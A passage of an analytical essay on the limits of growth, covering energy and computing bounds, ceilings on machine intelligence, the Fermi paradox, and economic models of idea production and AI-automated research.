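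That slip is minor, but the calculation also rests on doubtful assumptions. The 0.9 is a correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together, not how much energy each unit of growth requires. If energy use grew half as fast as output, the oceans would take about 54 years to boil. The calculation also assumes that whoever runs the economy keeps adding power stations on Earth until the oceans boil. With energy growth of 31.5%, waste heat would have warmed the planet by about 7°C after 21 years, nine years before that point. People or machines that cared about the planet would have a strong reason to stop, or to move their industry into space. So the calculation is better evidence for a limit of a few decades on explosive growth in energy use on Earth than for the end of civilisation.

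### Limits on computing

Computers have to get rid of heat too, and physics sets a minimum for how much they produce. Landauer's principle puts the energy needed to erase one bit of information at

E = k·T·ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 K, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. Nvidia rates its B200, an AI chip from the generation it announced in 2024, at a little over 2 × 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second on about 1,000 watts, or roughly 5 × 10^−13 joules per operation. If each operation erased a single bit, efficiency could double about 27 more times before reaching the bound. But an operation in an ordinary chip erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, about 17 doublings remain. At one doubling every two years, conventional chips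 would reach the bound in 35 to 55 years. Chips newer than the B200 have already made some of these gains.

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could run its steps backwards instead of erasing them might use less energy than it requires. Engineers have got around some earlier limits to computing, as the computer scientist Igor Markov describes in his 2014 survey of limits in manufacturing, energy, space, design effort and algorithms. If they can't get around Landauer's bound, more computing will eventually require proportionally more energy, as Naudé points out, and computing will then run into the same energy limits as everything else.

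The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a much higher ceiling by asking what one kilogram of matter could compute if all its mass were available as energy. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram, that is about 5 × 10^50. Starting from an ordinary computer that performed 10^10 operations a second, Lloyd found that progress at the pace of Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would reach this "ultimate laptop" in about 250 years. He thought the trend was highly unlikely to last that long. Vinding also reports a calculation by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, who found that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light.

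Physics permits far more than anyone knows how to build. Seth Lloyd's hypothetical laptop, a one-kilogram computer running at the limits of physics, would resemble a nuclear explosion more than a usable computer.

### The ceiling on machine intelligence

Faster computers don't necessarily make machines more intelligent, so intelligence might have its own limit. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) examine how far AI could progress beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as systems that outperform large groups of human experts at almost everything.

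The theoretical upper limit for intelligent agents is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives simpler ones a higher initial probability. It updates these probabilities as it makes observations, then picks the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. No agent can score higher than AIXI if we measure intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones.

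Computers can only approximate AIXI, however, and the approximations improve with more computing power. Brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing for each equal step in intelligence, so progress would slow unless someone found better methods. Intelligence in this sense therefore has a ceiling, but machines could keep getting closer to it forever, and nobody can tell from the theory when the gains would become too small to matter.

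Genewein and colleagues also list limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Signals can't travel faster than light, some experiments can't run faster than real time, building things takes time and energy, measurements are never perfectly precise, and some mathematical questions can't be answered by any program. They acknowledge that it's hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing. They consider a plateau near human level unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems. They also suggest that society might face a series of transformative changes instead of just one, but they don't assign this a probability.

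More ordinary obstacles are likely to limit progress before physics does. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year, with about 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from better algorithms. If spending kept growing at that rate, it would be nearly 10,000 times higher after ten years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise predicts that power, cooling and data centre construction will become limiting well before fundamental physics does.

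That paper models the effect with a ratio it calls physical headroom, which is the computing capacity that exists when AI would otherwise reach AGI, divided by the capacity AGI requires. With a headroom of 2, AGI arrives on time but superintelligence takes longer to follow. With a headroom of 0.75, both arrive late. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, but the model suggests how a lull could occur while computing capacity catches up.

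### The missing alien engineering

Murphy's arithmetic would also apply to other civilisations. One that started at our level of energy use and increased it by 2.3% a year would need its star's entire output within 1,300 years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age. It might capture that energy with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around the star, whose waste heat astronomers on Earth might detect. Astronomers have found no confirmed example. The Fermi paradox is the absence of any sign of other civilisations despite the galaxy's age and many planets.

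The astrophysicist Robin Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suggests that technology everywhere levels off at a fairly modest level. He supposes that the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000, an admittedly arbitrary estimate. They may be much more advanced than we are, but none has made another leap comparable to harnessing electricity. They have no Dyson spheres, either because these are impossible to build or because nobody needs that much power. Energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, so even humans may not always want more energy. The civilisations might send out robotic probes for a while, but would lose interest after repeatedly finding others like themselves.

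If Corbet is right, AI and biotechnology could be among the last big changes before a plateau. He thinks that if AI produces a technological singularity, it will affect the virtual world far more than the physical one. A civilisation could therefore make great progress in computing without doing anything visible from another star.

There are several rival explanations:

- Nobody else is there.
- Civilisations usually destroy themselves or collapse first. Naudé suggests that an industrial revolution may itself be what ends most of them.
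- Advanced civilisations have changed into forms that we can't recognise.
- They are deliberately leaving us alone, as if in a zoo.
- Astronomers have searched too little of the sky, in too few ways, to conclude anything.

The silence does little to separate these explanations, because all of them predict it. If an empty galaxy seemed twice as likely as one full of modest civilisations before anyone looked, it should still seem twice as likely after the searches found nothing. The silence does count against the idea that civilisations are common and routinely rebuild their galaxies.

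Corbet prefers a plateau because he thinks the least extraordinary explanation is the most likely, and because an empty galaxy would make humans exceptional. These are reasonable grounds for investigating the hypothesis, but weak evidence that it is true. He acknowledges one weakness, which is that every civilisation must either never send out self-copying probes or stop sending them after meeting enough unremarkable neighbours. One confirmed Dyson sphere would refute the hypothesis.

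### Near-zero growth and continued invention

Vinding concludes from the limits on computing, energy and the economy that growth rates must fall close to zero fairly soon on a cosmic timescale. Faster growth would bring the slowdown sooner. If the economy began to double every two weeks or so, as Hanson thinks it might, it would go through 10,000 years of growth at today's rate in less than a century. Vinding also suggests that growth rates may already have peaked, because the world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and by only about 3% when he wrote.

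People have predicted limits to growth before and been wrong, often because they underestimated how much food or fuel others would find. Vinding replies that the laws of physics are a much safer basis for predicting limits than guesses about oil reserves. He accepts that new physics might raise the limits, but points out that the real limits could also be far below present estimates.

As in the earlier battery example, growth can continue even as its rate approaches zero. Suppose a civilisation spreads outwards at a constant speed through evenly distributed matter. After t years, the volume it occupies is proportional to t³, so its resources grow at a rate of 3/t. After 1,000 years, they grow by 0.3% a year and take about 260 years to double; after 10,000 years, they grow by 0.03% a year and take about 2,600 years to double. This slowing growth could continue until the expansion of the universe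 carried the remaining galaxies out of reach.

Physics therefore rules out endless exponential growth in anything physical, but it doesn't determine when technology will plateau. Energy use could rise tenfold about four more times before it matched the sunlight falling on Earth, and about thirteen times before it matched the Sun's output. AI might lead people to reach those limits in one burst, later technologies might raise energy use toward them in stages, or invention might stall far below them. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that even a perfect heat engine has a maximum efficiency, but nobody could have used his result to predict when the electric motor would arrive.

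## Economic theories of whether ideas run out

Growth economists study how much effort invention takes and whether it takes more as knowledge accumulates. In their models, people produce ideas through effort, as they do cars or wheat, but ideas are far easier to share.

### Ideas as recipes

In *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth*, Paul Romer compares production to cooking. People rearrange cheap ingredients into something more valuable, and if they only did more of the same cooking, they would eventually run out of ingredients. He argues that growth comes from better recipes. One of his examples is a coffee shop where medium and large cups take the same lid, so the owner has to stock only one kind.

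Any number of bakers can use the same recipe at once, whereas they have to divide a sack of flour. Economists call this property of recipes and other ideas nonrivalry. In the formula Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), doubling the machines (K) and the workers (L) doubles output (Y) but leaves output per worker unchanged. Doubling the level of technology (A) as well quadruples output, and the new workers can use the same ideas as the existing ones. Income per person can therefore rise even with a fixed supply of materials, as long as A keeps rising. Because a good invention can serve ten billion people as easily as ten, the total number of inventors also matters more than their share of the population.

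When ideas are shared, inventors collect only part of the benefit. In the Econlib encyclopedia entry *Compound Rates of Growth*, Romer recalls paying a thousand dollars per million transistors for computer memory in 1985 and less than ten dollars in 2005, although he had done nothing to lower the price. Invention can therefore be slow because research pays too little, even if good ideas are plentiful.

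### The number of possible ideas

Romer's second argument is that there are far too many possible recipes to exhaust. His example in the encyclopedia entry is mixing four of the roughly one hundred elements in whole-number proportions from 1 to 10, which gives 330 billion recipes. Testing a thousand a day would take nearly a million years.

That is too high, because he counts copper, tin, iron and zinc as a different recipe from tin, copper, zinc and iron. He counts each recipe 24 times, so the correct figures are about 13.5 billion recipes and 37,000 years. Romer's essay has the same mistake where he writes that ten elements allow more recipes than there have been seconds since the big bang. If we ignore order and proportions, it takes 16 elements to exceed that number.

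His general point still holds after the corrections, because chemists can also vary the temperature and pressure, use more elements, or build ordered structures such as proteins. But the corrections do show that some sets of combinations are small enough to test completely. Robots could test all 13.5 billion four-element mixtures in 37 years at a rate of a million a day.

Romer's favourite evidence that good recipes remain undiscovered is the cow, a mobile chemical refinery that finds its own raw materials, turns grass into milk, repairs most of its own faults and builds its own replacement. Someone who had never seen a cow would not think it possible. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce one, so the cow also shows how long a search can take.

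Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, used Romer's argument in a 2022 talk to argue that the fear of "peak ideas" repeats the mistake of people who expected farmland, coal or oil to run out. When whale oil grew scarce, for example, people switched to kerosene. People who worry that ideas will run out compare them to low-hanging fruit, exhausted mines and overfished ponds, as if ideas were physical things. Crawford replies that the space of possible molecules and DNA sequences is astronomically large and that we've barely begun to explore it. He says that ideas may get harder to find, but that we also get better at finding them, with more researchers, more money and tools such as the internet.

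A vast stock of possible ideas doesn't show that the useful ones are easy to find. A library of every possible 300-page book would contain a cure for every curable disease, but almost all of its books would be gibberish, and a reader could search for a lifetime without finding a coherent sentence. The fishing comparison is also better than Crawford allows. People can use an idea again and again but discover it only once. After Mendeleev discovered the periodic table, other chemists had to look for something harder to discover.

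Crawford's claim that we get better at searching is a stronger argument, but it depends on how the number of researchers and their tools change. He suggests that slower population growth may be the greatest threat to long-run growth.

### The cost of testing combinations

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman 1998) models the cost of searching for new ideas. In the model, inventors combine pairs of existing ideas, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to get better varieties. If a combination works, inventors can use it in later combinations. Edison's light bulb, for instance, came from trying thousands of filament materials, and it then made desk lamps and headlights possible.

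The economist Matt Clancy illustrates the process with 100 starting ideas. They make 4,950 pairs, most of them worthless. Suppose that 1% work, that testing a pair costs $1 million, and that inventors test every new pair in each period. If we round the number of successes down each time, the process runs as follows:

| Period | Ideas available | New pairs to test | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
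| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion |

The United States produced about $21 trillion of output in 2020. Testing every new pair would cost less than a tenth of that in period 5 and seven times that in period 6. Until period 6, the number of ideas limits invention, and progress speeds up as ideas accumulate. From then on, there are always more candidates than anyone can afford to test, so research spending determines the rate of progress. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited by "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

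Once spending is the limit, the model can produce steady exponential growth. Successful ideas raise income, some of the income pays for research, and the research produces more successful ideas. But this depends on the share of combinations that work staying at 1%. If that share halved every time the research budget doubled, the number of successful ideas each year would never rise, however much people spent. Weitzman found that growth can stop altogether if combining ideas gets hard enough, and can become infinite if combining them gets easier, but we can't tell from his model which to expect.

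It does offer an explanation of why growth was slow for so long before accelerating. Roger Koppl and three colleagues (2019) got a similar curve from a model in which people combine things at random and keep whatever is useful. They argue that an industrial revolution would have happened somewhere eventually, whatever the local institutions. This is a neat result, although many other models also produce a long slow period followed by a fast one.

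### The idea production function

Most growth models leave out the individual combinations and use a single equation for the pace of invention, the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

- A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is how much people add to it per year.
- L is research effort, for example the number of researchers. (In the formula for output, L meant all labour.)
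- θ is a constant for how productive research is in general.
- λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers invent twice as much. If λ is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if better instruments and theories make the next discovery easier, and negative if the easy discoveries are gone and that matters more.

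Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ · L^λ · A^(φ−1). Whether φ is above or below 1 therefore decides what happens when the number of researchers stays the same. The table starts with A at 1 and growth of 1% a year:

| φ | A after 100 years | A after 1,000 years | Growth rate in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | infinite | – | infinite |
| 1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 1% |
| 0 | 2 | 11 | 0.5% |
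| −2 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.25% |

Suppose the number of researchers is fixed. When φ is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and A becomes infinite in a finite time. Nothing physical can become infinite, so some limit outside the equation would have to prevent this. When φ is exactly 1, growth is steady, as in Romer's 1990 model. When φ is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero, but A still rises without limit. The equation therefore never produces a plateau for any fixed value of φ, but this follows from its assumed form and is not evidence about the world. If technology has a ceiling, φ must keep falling as A approaches it.

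Growth can stay steady with φ below 1 only if research effort keeps growing. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ must rise as fast as A^(1−φ), so

growth of A = λ × growth of L / (1 − φ)

With λ = 1 and φ = −2, technology grows a third as fast as research effort. Growth of 1% a year then requires research effort to grow 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. *The End of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) uses the equivalent of these values, which come from case studies by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

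### A thousand times as much research

Now suppose that AI multiplies research effort by 1,000 and then holds it there. A is 1 at the start and had been growing by 1% a year, so θ · L was 0.01 and becomes 10. The equation is then dA/dt = 10/A², and solving it gives

A³ = 1 + 30t

where t is the number of years since AI arrived.

| Years after AI | Level of technology | Growth rate | Added to A per year |
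|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 32% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 3.3% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 14.4 | 0.33% | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 0.033% | 0.010 |

In the first year, technology more than triples, which would have taken a thousand years with the old research effort. After 33 years, growth is back at 1%, and it keeps falling. People living in year 100 would look back at the rapid transition, see very little progress in their own time, and might reasonably conclude that invention was finished.

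Progress slows but does not stop. Technology doubles again between years 100 and 800, and in year 1,000 the yearly addition to A is still about what it was just before AI arrived. A few decades of growth figures could nevertheless make the slowdown look like a plateau.

The thousandfold increase in effort is also only as much as 3% annual growth would produce in about 230 years. If human societies had never built AI and could have sustained that growth, their technology would have overtaken the AI path after about 300 years. They would have needed a thousand times as many researchers by year 230, and still more after that.

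### More draws from a thinner tail

The idea production function takes φ as given. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) tries to explain how steady growth can arise when good ideas become very scarce. He joins Weitzman's model of combining ideas with an older one by Samuel Kortum, in which each new idea has a quality drawn at random from a distribution and people use only the best one found so far.

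Later draws rarely beat the best one so far. After K draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, just as today has a 1/K chance of being the hottest of K recorded days if the climate isn't changing. If draws come from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of beating the current best is one in two when that best is 0, about one in six when it is 1, and only about one in 3.5 million when it is 5. Such a distribution has a thin tail, meaning that exceptional values are extremely rare.

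Kortum needed a thick-tailed distribution, the Pareto, to get steady growth from a number of draws that grew exponentially. Jones instead lets the number of draws grow faster than exponentially. If each of N ingredients is either in a recipe or not, there are 2^N recipes. Suppose the chance that a recipe is better than x is e^(−x), another thin tail. The best of K recipes then has a quality of about ln K, which is N × ln 2 when K is 2^N, so doubling the number of ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe. If researchers increase the number of ingredients at a constant percentage rate, technology grows at that rate too, because the number of recipes grows fast enough to offset the increasing scarcity of better ones.

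This balance depends on the shape of the tail. The table assumes that N grows by 2% a year:

| Distribution of recipe quality | Quality of the best recipe | Eventual growth of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a fixed maximum | approaches the maximum | falls to zero: a plateau |
| Gompertz (extremely thin tail) | proportional to log N | a fixed amount a year, so the growth rate falls towards zero |
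| Normal | proportional to √N | 1% a year |
| Exponential | proportional to N | 2% a year |
| Lognormal (slightly thicker tail) | rises roughly as e^√N | keeps speeding up |

Nobody has observed the distribution, so Jones cites patents as indirect evidence. Kortum's model implies a constant flow of valuable new ideas. That matched the patent counts for 1915, 1950 and 1985, when American inventors received roughly 40,000 patents in each year. Jones's model implies a rising flow, because each improvement is small and growth needs more and more of them. In 2019 the US patent office granted 390,000 patents, about half to foreign inventors. A separate count of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, but it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980.

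Even a perfect measure of ideas would be of little help in predicting the distant future, because two distributions can look alike over the range reached so far and differ completely beyond it, as exponential and logistic growth do.

A more basic objection is that nobody could evaluate so many recipes. Just 266 ingredients can form about 10^80 recipes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and adding one more ingredient doubles the total. Jones replies that people can discard bad ideas at a glance. George Akerlof is said to have remarked that most combinations are like chicken ice cream, and chess grandmasters find strong moves without examining every line of play. Jones adds that the number of record-setting ideas per researcher can stay constant in his model, so each researcher needs to study only a manageable number closely.

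That works if experts can recognise whole regions of bad recipes without testing them. A chemist can reject chicken ice cream from experience, but often can't tell without a test which of two similar molecules will be toxic. If every recipe costs even a tiny amount to check, the balance fails and progress would slow down, because research budgets grow exponentially at best and the number of recipes grows much faster.

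### When the number of researchers falls

In Jones's recipe model, the number of ingredients grows because the number of researchers does. In his paper on population, he considers what happens if the number of researchers shrinks instead. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman on average. According to United Nations figures from 2019, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

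Jones simplifies the model by having everyone produce ideas as well as goods. Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year when the population starts to shrink by 1% a year. The total number of person-years lived from then on equals just 100 years at the starting population. With λ = 1, technology therefore levels off where a constant population would have taken it in 100 years. That is 1.6 times its starting level if φ = −2, and only 2.7 times even if φ = 1. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

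With φ below 1, the same equation gives steady growth when research effort grows exponentially, slowing progress when effort is constant, and a plateau when effort shrinks exponentially. The plateau can occur even if technology has no ceiling, because too few people would be left to look for new ideas, and almost all possible ideas would remain undiscovered.

Jones also finds that higher birth rates might come too late. In his model, each extra person is valuable partly because of the ideas they produce, but that benefit becomes tiny once there is a lot of knowledge per person. If a shrinking society waits to raise its birth rate until technology is growing by less than about 0.1% a year, even the best policy for its members eventually leads to a falling population. The threshold depends on his assumptions about what people value. He stresses that this is not a forecast and suggests several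 ways things could turn out differently. Groups with many children could come to make up more of the population, medicine could reduce mortality to zero, or AI could produce enough ideas to make up for the missing people.

### Counting AI systems as researchers

If AI systems can do the same work as researchers, L becomes the number of people plus the number of AI systems. Research effort then depends on chips, electricity and money, all of which can grow while the population shrinks. That removes the cause of the Empty Planet, although φ may be no higher than before.

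Continued growth therefore depends on whether AI gives research a single boost or keeps adding to it. In the thousandfold example, growth fades because effort stays constant after the jump. If effort instead kept growing by 3% a year, technology growth would settle at 1% a year. Another thousandfold jump in year 100 would raise technology from 14.4 to 67 within ten years, which most people would call a further wave. But computing can't grow exponentially for ever, for the physical reasons already given. Once computing stopped growing, effort would be constant and progress would slow again.

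A thousand AI systems may also invent much less than a thousand times as much as one system, because copies of the same program could easily pursue the same promising ideas and make the same mistakes. If λ were 0.5, multiplying research effort by 1,000 would make invention only about 32 times faster.

Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alex Oettl (2019) doubt that AI can keep up with the growing number of possible combinations of ideas. In their model, researchers become less able to search these combinations as they multiply, so progress slows but never stops. Better AI extends the range that researchers can search, but the number of ideas can always grow beyond that range. The US patent system has more than 150,000 detailed categories of technology, and treating each as a single ingredient gives about 10^45,000 combinations, too many for any computer to check. AI might still find good combinations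 by learning which kinds to ignore, and it can help researchers find solutions that already exist in other fields.

All of this assumes that an AI system can do everything a researcher does. If AI could do only nine-tenths of the work and people had to do the rest, a shrinking population could still hold research back, however many AI systems there were.

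## Economic models of growth after AI automates research

Economists have recently built several models of how far a small human share of research can hold back a large machine share. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set up the problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They divide production into tasks and treat AI as the latest form of automation, which moves tasks from people to machines. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) summarize the result that growth can explode if AI takes over every task in both research and the production of goods, but that any remaining tasks may act as bottlenecks. Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, uses the 2019 model to look for an outcome between growth that slows to a halt and unbounded growth.

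Better technology raises output, but it doesn't by itself produce more human researchers. Automating research matters so much because the extra output can then pay for more research machines, which improve technology again. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how much extra output each round produces.

Suppose that machines do all the research, people still help to make goods, the population is constant, and capital has a weight of one-third in production (the α of the earlier formula). A 1% improvement in technology then eventually raises output and capital by 1/(1 − α)%, or 1.5%. More capital means more machines doing research, so research also rises by 1.5%. In the idea production function, this eventually raises technology by 1.5% × λ/(1 − φ). If λ is 1 and φ is −2, technology rises by another 0.5%, then 0.25%, then 0.125%, and the feedback fades. If φ were 0.5, the increases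 would be 3% and then 9%, and growth would explode. With λ at 1, the break-even value of φ is −0.5.

If machines also make all the goods, including more machines, α rises to 1 and 1/(1 − α) grows without limit, so the loop speeds up whatever the value of φ. In these equations, automating both research and production therefore produces explosive growth even if ideas get harder to find so quickly that automating research alone would not.

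### Weak links

Things change again if people have to do some of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti combine the tasks in this way:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of task i. Within a task, machines and people can fully replace each other. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily more output from one task can make up for less from another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones, which economists call weak links, limit total output. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because its rubber O-ring seals had become brittle in the cold.

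With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If each task has an output of 2, total output is 1. If machines then make the output of one task infinite, total output rises only to 2.

More generally, suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

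Software is about 2% of the American economy. With σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore raise output by about 2%. For a larger case, Jones and Tonetti take all the cognitive work that someone could do remotely at a computer, which they put at half of labour's two-thirds share of income, or a third of the economy. With σ = 0.3, infinite productivity at all of it raises output by about 19% (they print 18%, apparently a rounding slip). The result depends heavily on σ:

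| σ | Software (2%) | Cognitive work (one-third) | Half the economy | 95% of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% | 2.1-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% | 3.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 2-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.75 | 6% | 3.4-fold | 8-fold | 8,000-fold |

At σ = 1 every gain is infinite, because no task is essential any more.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 partly because of studies of how easily machines replace labour across the whole economy. One survey of these studies supports an average of 0.3, and two recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates should be higher than σ because they also count the switching of tasks from people to machines. Computers provide more evidence. A chip holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. Computing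 became so cheap that people spent a smaller share of their income on it, as the model predicts when σ is below 1.

The 19% estimate is probably too low even if σ is right, because it leaves out job changes. If all the cognitive workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48%. Not all programmers would be good electricians, so the true figure might be between 19% and 48%, but both are far from infinite. The software calculation also counts only what software does now. Free software might take over other tasks, which would make the share s larger than 2%.

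### What past automation contributed

To apply the model to the future, Jones and Tonetti first had to measure how many tasks machines had already taken over. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, whether machines did them. For American private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

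A firm automates a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so it gains only afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the sector would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (TFP) up to 2023. Machines would have kept improving at the same third of the tasks, but people's slower improvement at the rest would have limited growth.

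These figures are fragile. Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and if the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1. The estimates have also changed as the work has developed. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The 87% comes from the 29 March version, which is still marked as preliminary.

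### Three long-run cases

In the full model, inventions improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the higher output pays for more research. The long-run outcome depends on the last few human tasks.

*Some tasks always need people.* Jones and Tonetti suggest that some work, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, will need people for at least several decades. If 5% of tasks can never be automated and machines become infinitely good at the rest, output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. Moving the displaced workers into the remaining tasks would raise output further, but only by a finite amount. Growth then falls to the pace at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti set this pace at 0.5% a year, so output would take about 140 years to double.

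This case is a one-off transition, and output would eventually stop growing completely if people didn't improve at all. Even then, machines could keep improving without limit at tasks where further improvement was worth almost nothing, so invention would continue but make hardly anyone richer.

*The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.* Jones and Tonetti use this assumption as their baseline, and growth keeps rising in their simulations. They note that other versions of it can produce either explosive growth or growth that stays finite.

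*Machines eventually do everything.* Growth explodes, and income becomes infinite at a finite date.

The last two cases count against a plateau, at least within the model. They are less informative about further waves. The model combines all inventions into a single smooth stock of ideas, so a series of separate upheavals would look the same as one long acceleration.

### Two calibrations and their dates

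Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues the pattern of automation in private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The table shows the baseline case, in which the human share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it.

| | Past pattern continues | Everything improves like computers |
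|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Feedback strength (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Eventual result | 19% growth a year | infinite income before 2060 |

If the past pattern continues, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. All three long-run cases look the same for about 75 years.

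When the model uses numbers from the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth in this scenario reaches 13% in slides from a talk Jones gave on 1 May (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026), up from just under 10% in the March version. But the March simulation starts with growth at 4.2%, about twice the long-run American average. The economy hasn't started on this path, so 2060 is probably too early even if the rest of the model is right.

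The feedback strength Φ measures how far each round of invention and automation feeds the next. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, growth eventually settles at

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

This gives growth of 19% if Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1% a year. The result is extremely sensitive to Φ, as growth would settle at 9% if Φ were 0.90 and at 49% if it were 0.98. It also requires the population to grow forever. If the population stopped growing, the formula would give zero and progress in the baseline would slow, although the slowdown would take a very long time with Φ so close to 1.

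Weak links affect Φ as well. Jones and Tonetti relate it to the data through

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the yearly rate of automation, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve and 3% is the growth of total output. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, Φ comes out very close to 1. If σ were 0.5, a value within the range of the studies of capital and labour, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would eventually explode even if AI merely continued the past pattern. If σ were 0.2, Φ would be about 0.9. Past data therefore can't tell us which side of the line we are on.

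### Adding ceilings on hardware and software

Jones and Tonetti's model does not limit how good a machine can become, how much energy it uses or how many machines fit on the planet, so its dates for infinite income do not account for the limits on energy and computing described earlier.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, includes some of these limits in its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE, 2025). GATE links investment in computing to the share of tasks that AI can do, and feeds the resulting output back into investment. It also puts ceilings on the efficiency of hardware (how much computing a given amount of spending on chips provides) and of software (how much an AI system achieves with that computing). Once both are near their ceilings, further research adds little, and AI's capacity can grow only if people or machines build more chips.

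A simplified calculation shows what a ceiling on efficiency does to the path. If machines do everything, the economy grows at

investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that each dollar of capital initially produces 40 cents of output a year. These numbers give annual growth of 3%. If inventors raised output per dollar of capital to $1, growth would be 15%, and at $4 it would be 75%. Growth explodes if output per dollar of capital keeps rising without limit, but if it can't exceed $1, growth climbs to 15% and stays there.

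If efficiency has a ceiling, output grows exponentially at a fast but steady rate instead of explosively, and it still doubles every five years after technology stops improving.

GATE's users supply the ceilings as assumptions, so the model can't establish how high they are. These assumptions also affect when the levelling-off happens. Physics gives some guidance on the hardware limit, but the software limit is much harder to estimate because nobody knows how little computing an intelligent system needs.

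### The case for a large burst

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a much faster start than Jones and Tonetti do, with a century of progress in a decade. The idea production function can show how much extra research that would take. With the same numbers as in the thousandfold example (growth of 1% a year before AI, λ = 1 and φ = −2), a century of progress multiplies the level of technology by about 2.7. To achieve that in ten years, AI would have to multiply research effort by about 64 and keep it at that level. With λ at 0.5, it would have to multiply research effort by about 4,100.

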